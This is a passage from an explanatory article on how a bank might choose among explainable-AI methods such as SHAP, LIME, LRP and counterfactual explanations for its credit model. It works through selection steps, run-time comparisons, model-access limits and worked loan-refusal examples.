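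| Fairness of explanations | supported indirectly, since every person is entitled to a true explanation | supported indirectly, for the same reason | supported indirectly, for the same reason | useful for documenting differences between groups |
| Causality, manifold closeness and model agnosticism | not required | not required | not required | not required |

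## Choosing a method from a stated goal

A bank can give lawful reasons for a refusal without showing the applicant how to get the loan. If it wants an explanation to do a particular job, it can start from that job and work in five steps:

1. Name the user and the action that the explanation should make possible.
2. Say what would count as success, in a form that someone can measure.
3. Separate the properties the explanation must have from those the bank would merely prefer.
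4. Rule out every method that lacks a required property or that the bank cannot run on its model.
5. Test the remaining methods on the task, and include a group that gets no explanation.

A method that lacks a required property is ruled out, whatever its other strengths. A weighted score instead lets those strengths compensate. Sovrano and colleagues consider stability mandatory, for example, but in their AI Act ranking DiCE partly makes up for the lowest possible stability mark with good marks elsewhere. The list of requirements should be short, because each one rules out methods. Preferred properties matter when several methods do about equally well in the test.

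### Earlier guides to choosing

*How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) presents two documents for data scientists. An "ID card" describes a method: which data and models it works with, what information it returns, and how fast and how faithful it is. A "needs card" describes the user, what they want to know, and any constraints. A questionnaire for filling in the needs card covers whether the user would accept an approximation of the model, how much time they have to read, and which features or records the bank may not reveal. Hashemi and colleagues' list of properties omits privacy, but privacy can decide which method to choose. For example, a loan officer may learn a lot from the records of similar customers, but the bank could not send those records to an applicant.

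Vermeire and colleagues keep needs and methods on separate cards because one need can depend on several properties, and one property can serve several needs. They found no general rule for matching needs to methods, so an expert has to match them case by case and write down the reasons and risks. Hashemi instead uses fixed tables to match them.

The cards cover most of the first four steps but have no entry for a measure of success. To validate a choice, Vermeire and colleagues planned to demonstrate the method to the user and discuss it. That would show whether the user likes the explanation, but an explanation the user likes may not help them. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), a study of 30 people, those who preferred maps of important features did not perform best with them.

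IBM's AI Explainability 360 is a free software toolkit with a decision tree for choosing among its methods. As Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe it, the user answers a few questions. Should the explanation be fixed or interactive? Should it cover the data or the model, and one prediction or all of them? Should it consist of features or of similar cases? They follow three people at a bank through the tree:

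- A loan officer who wants to check an approval reaches ProtoDash, which finds similar past applicants.
- A refused applicant who wants to know why, and what to change, reaches the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). It looks for the features that are just enough to keep the decision and for those that must stay absent.
- An executive who wants an overview reaches ProfWeight, which uses a complex network to train a simpler model.

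The tree is quicker to use than the cards, but its questions are about the form of the explanation, not what someone will do with it. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all belong to the branch for explaining single predictions in terms of features, so the tree would not distinguish an applicant who wants reasons from one who wants advice. The tree also has no question about access to the model. CEM needs the model's internals, so a bank that rents a closed model could not follow the recommendation for the applicant.

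Two years later, in *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) reported on a financial institution that had drawn up its own questions. They matched LIME and SHAP to the question of which features drove a decision, and CEM to the question of which small change would alter it. This separates the reasons for a decision from advice on how to change it, which the tree does not do. But they learned that the toolkit's methods had inspired some of the questions. A team that starts with the available software may end up choosing goals to fit it.

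In *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, Vlases and Morrison (2026) propose letting users ask questions in their own words and having a language model pick the explanation method. They point out that two people can ask the same question for different reasons. Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want to contest the decision or to reverse it, so the system may have to ask about the user's goal before choosing a method.

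### Why exact Shapley values take so long

Run time and model agnosticism matter mainly in the fourth step, because they limit which methods the bank can use at all.

An exact SHAP calculation needs the model's output for every combination of present and absent features. Each added feature doubles the number of combinations, so n features have 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for 10 features and about a million for 20. If the method fills in the absent features with values from each of 150 past applicants and averages the outputs, a single explanation with 10 features takes about 150,000 runs of the model.

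Sampling avoids most of this computation. A feature's Shapley value is also its average effect over all the orders in which the features could be added one at a time, and a program can estimate that average from a random sample of orders. With 30 features, 1,000 random orders require about 31,000 outputs instead of more than a billion. The estimate has random error, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP, the standard model-agnostic version, samples combinations of features instead of orders and fits a weighted linear function to the outputs.

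Tree SHAP is faster for models built from decision trees. Many combinations of features lead to the same end point in a tree, so the algorithm can process them together, and its run time depends on the size of the trees instead of doubling with each feature. Alibi's *Algorithm overview*, the guide to an open-source explanation library, lists two variants that treat absent features differently, so the user still has to decide what "absent" should mean. Other models don't get this speedup. In *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), researchers could not apply Tree SHAP to a neural network, and explaining a sample of cases took over two weeks on three virtual machines.

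Amortised methods do most of their computation during training, so they can explain each new case almost immediately. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a network called ShapPFN on 256,000 artificial datasets. It computes each prediction as a base value plus one contribution per feature. For random groups of features, training penalises any difference between the base value plus the group's contributions and the network's average output when the other features take values from random records. Explaining 50 cases took ShapPFN 0.06 seconds on average and KernelSHAP 610 seconds, though a few slow datasets raised KernelSHAP's average, and its median was about 114 seconds. The two methods' contributions agreed closely (R² = 0.96), but Sena and Azevedo compared them only on datasets with few features because KernelSHAP was too slow for the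 rest. ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so a bank would have to replace its lending model to use it.

### Timings from 2020 to 2026

Hashemi and colleagues cite one old comparison to support their view that LRP is fast. *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Structured Data using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Ullah, Rios and colleagues, 2020) timed three methods on a neural network for card fraud and customer departures. More recent timings come from *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which tested explanations in business research, and *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques* (de Lima and Pisani, 2026), which ran five kinds of card-fraud model on one ordinary computer.

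| Source | LIME | SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues, 2020 | 22 s | 108 s | 1–2 s |
| *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, 2024 | about 0.1 s | about 30–90 s | – |
| de Lima and Pisani, 2026 | 0.02–0.41 s, after 2–4 s of set-up | 0.01–1.72 s | – |

The rows come from different models and computers, so they don't show that either method has become faster. They do show that the 108 seconds reported for SHAP doesn't hold in general. In de Lima and Pisani's tests, SHAP took at most 0.06 seconds on neural networks and up to 1.72 seconds on random forests, which combine many decision trees. Which method is faster can also change. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) found LIME much faster than SHAP, while *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) found Tree SHAP much faster than LIME on a tree-based model. A bank should therefore time the candidate methods on its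 own model.

The stated goal also needs a deadline, since extra speed helps little once an explanation arrives in time. A fraud analyst who opens a blocked payment can wait 1.72 seconds for an explanation. Belgian customs receives 9.5 declarations a second, so explaining all of them at 1.72 seconds each would require 17 computers. Vermeire and colleagues' questionnaire therefore includes a question about whether the user always needs an explanation or only on request. If officers open one declaration in a hundred and only those need explanations, one computer is enough.

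### What access to the model allows

A bank needs a model-agnostic method if a supplier runs the model and the bank can only submit applications and read the scores. Alibi's *Algorithm overview* notes that such methods can work through an online service.

Model agnosticism also helps a bank compare models. If the bank explained one model with LIME and another with a method that uses the network's internals, it could not tell whether a difference between the explanations came from the models or the methods. Using LIME for both avoids this problem.

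An auditor with access to a model's internals can learn more than one limited to model-agnostic methods, which reveal only how the model responds to the inputs someone tries. An auditor who reads the formula would immediately see the programming error that rewards very large debts, while one who can only submit applications would have to think of trying such a debt. Reading the code might also reveal that a model was built to deceive LIME and SHAP.

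Access to a neural network's internals can also save time, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every feature. A developer without access has to estimate each gradient by raising and lowering the feature, which takes 60 runs for 30 features. According to *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, these estimates can be inaccurate where the output changes steeply. The paper also reports that gradients and LIME scores were highly correlated, so a developer with access may not need LIME.

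LRP depends on such access. Hashemi and colleagues call it model-agnostic, but they also say that it works by propagating a prediction backwards through a neural network, which is impossible without the network's internals. In its basic form, LRP starts with the output and passes "relevance" R back from each neuron j to the neurons i that feed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢ × wᵢⱼ / Σₖ (aₖ × wₖⱼ) ] × Rⱼ

aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j. If the loan formula is treated as a one-layer network, LRP assigns 6 to income, 2 to years in job and −3 to debt, which add up to the refused applicant's score of 5. A larger network has hidden neurons, and someone who sees only its inputs and outputs doesn't know those neurons' activity or weights. A bank with a closed model therefore can't use LRP, so LRP's running time of 1 to 2 seconds is irrelevant to it.

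### One refusal and four goals

The refused applicant, (3, 2, 1), has a score of 5. Suppose that the bank's pool of applicants has changed since the earlier calculations, and the average applicant is now (4, 3, 1), with a score of 8. Feature attribution divides the gap of 3 points as follows:

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
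| Years in job | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Debt | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

Debt contributes nothing to the refusal, because the applicant owes exactly as much as the average. But debt is the cheapest thing to change in euros, since repaying 3,333 euros would secure the loan. One explanation can therefore correctly give income and years in the job as the reasons for the refusal, while another correctly points to paying off some debt, which may be the best advice.

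The first four steps lead to different shortlists for different goals:

| Goal | Action | Measure of success | Required | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating reasons | the applicant checks or contests the refusal | mistakes in test records that people notice | faithfulness; no principal reason missing | LIME, counterfactual explanations |
| Giving advice | the applicant changes something and reapplies | approvals within a year | a change that leads to approval; actionability; side effects included | LIME, SHAP |
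| Finding errors | the developer corrects the model | planted faults found, with few false alarms | faithfulness; coverage of unusual cases | SHAP for this applicant alone |
| Detecting bias | the auditor reports a feature or clears it | planted discriminatory rules found, with few false alarms | faithfulness for every group | any single explanation |

LIME would be misleading as a statement of the bank's reasons. Its weights of 2, 1 and −3 make debt look most important, although this applicant's debt was average. SHAP suits this goal, and the formula is simple enough for a clerk to do the subtraction by hand.

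If the goal is to advise a refused applicant, the contribution of 0 would steer them away from the easiest solution, but a search over permitted changes would find it. To test the advice, the bank could send some refused applicants only the reasons and others the reasons with advice. If 20% would normally get a loan within a year, the bank would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%.

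Suppose a programmer mistakenly types a plus sign before the debt term. The applicant owes the same amount as the average applicant, so SHAP still gives debt a contribution of 0, and its explanation is the same as for the correct formula. LIME's weight for debt changes from −3 to 3, which exposes the mistake. To find the mistake with SHAP, a developer has to look at applicants whose debts differ from the average.

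The auditor suspects that counting years in the job puts parents who took time off at a disadvantage. The auditor cannot confirm this from one applicant's contribution of −1. But if half the applicants are such parents and average two years in the job, while the others average four, the contributions average −1 for the parents and +1 for everyone else. The auditor can then investigate that 2-point gap. Whether it is unfair depends partly on whether years in the job predict repayment.

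### When properties conflict

Even after the bank has chosen a type of explanation, desirable properties can pull in different directions. The applicant might want advice that is cheap, quick to carry out and sparse. With income unchanged, the options include:

| Option | Features changed | Repayment | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3,333 euros | none |
| B | 1 | nothing | 12 months |
| C | 2 | 1,667 euros | 6 months |
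| D | 2 | 3,333 euros | 6 months |

A is a better choice than D because it costs the same, takes less time and changes fewer features. A, B and C each have some advantage over the others. Hashemi and colleagues describe a method by Wang and colleagues that looks for the "skyline", the set of all options for which no alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

One way to choose among them is to set a limit on one property and optimise another. An applicant who needs the loan within six months can set that as the limit and minimise the repayment, which gives C. If the bank had instead limited the advice to one feature, that would have ruled out C.

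Algorithms more often add the properties together with weights, but this can miss reasonable options. Here, each month of waiting saves about 278 euros. If the bank puts a price on each month and looks for the lowest total, a price above 278 euros selects A and a price below it selects B. C is never the single best option, although many people might prefer it. Limits are also easier to explain, since "within six months" means more to an applicant than a weight in a formula.

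The bank can also give more than one explanation. A letter could state the reasons for the refusal and then list A, B and C as ways to get the loan, under separate headings so that nobody mistakes the advice for the reasons. This takes longer to read, which is a reason to leave out options such as D.

If no single explanation can meet all the requirements, narrowing the goal may help. For example, an auditor can use one kind of Shapley value to investigate whether a model uses ethnicity directly, and another to investigate whether other features act as proxies for it.

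Sometimes the fourth step rules out every method. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) advises designers to then reconsider the explanation's scope, type, format or interactivity. The bank can also reconsider the model. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, asks organisations to consider whether an interpretable model would be better in their situation and, if they choose an opaque one, whether the added explanation tools are suitable.

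An interpretable model can be nearly as accurate as the best alternatives. In a home-equity credit competition that Arya and colleagues describe, a model with two rules of three conditions each was 72% accurate, while the best models reached about 74%. But the comparison depends on which errors matter. On one of de Lima and Pisani's fraud datasets, logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, had the best average accuracy across fraudulent and genuine payments, but only 6% of its fraud alerts were correct, compared with 89% for a random forest.

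### Whether structured choice beats habit

No published experiment appears to have compared choosing an explanation method in a structured way with the usual habit of picking one that is popular and easy to install. That habit leads people to choose different methods. Of the 34 people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 24 had used feature attribution, and between them they had used 16 different techniques.

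In a case study by Arya and colleagues, engineers at a chip factory wanted a small decision tree, so the IBM team used ProfWeight to build a more accurate one. The engineers then controlled some of the factors it identified more tightly, and the number of wafers that met specifications rose by 1.3%. This is a good example of fitting the method to the user and measuring a practical result, but no other team tried a different method on the same problem. In another case, experts found about 80% of CEM's explanations of wrongly classified complaints reasonable, against 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME. That comparison measured how convincing the explanations were, and only for the model's mistakes.

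Vlases and Morrison did not compare their language-model assistant with letting users choose a method themselves, which they leave to future work. They also support their premise that users choose unreliably mainly with argument.

Choosing a method carefully may sometimes make little difference. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of 213 people, participants felt they performed better with explanations, but how demanding they found the task did not differ significantly between the three formats. This result covers only explanation formats and how participants felt, so it doesn't show whether they reached the right answer.

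To test the five steps directly, researchers would give several data-science teams the same model and the same users. Half the teams would follow the steps, and half would choose a method as they normally do. The researchers would then compare how well the users did their task. They should also record the hours each team spent, because a small improvement may not justify weeks of preparation.
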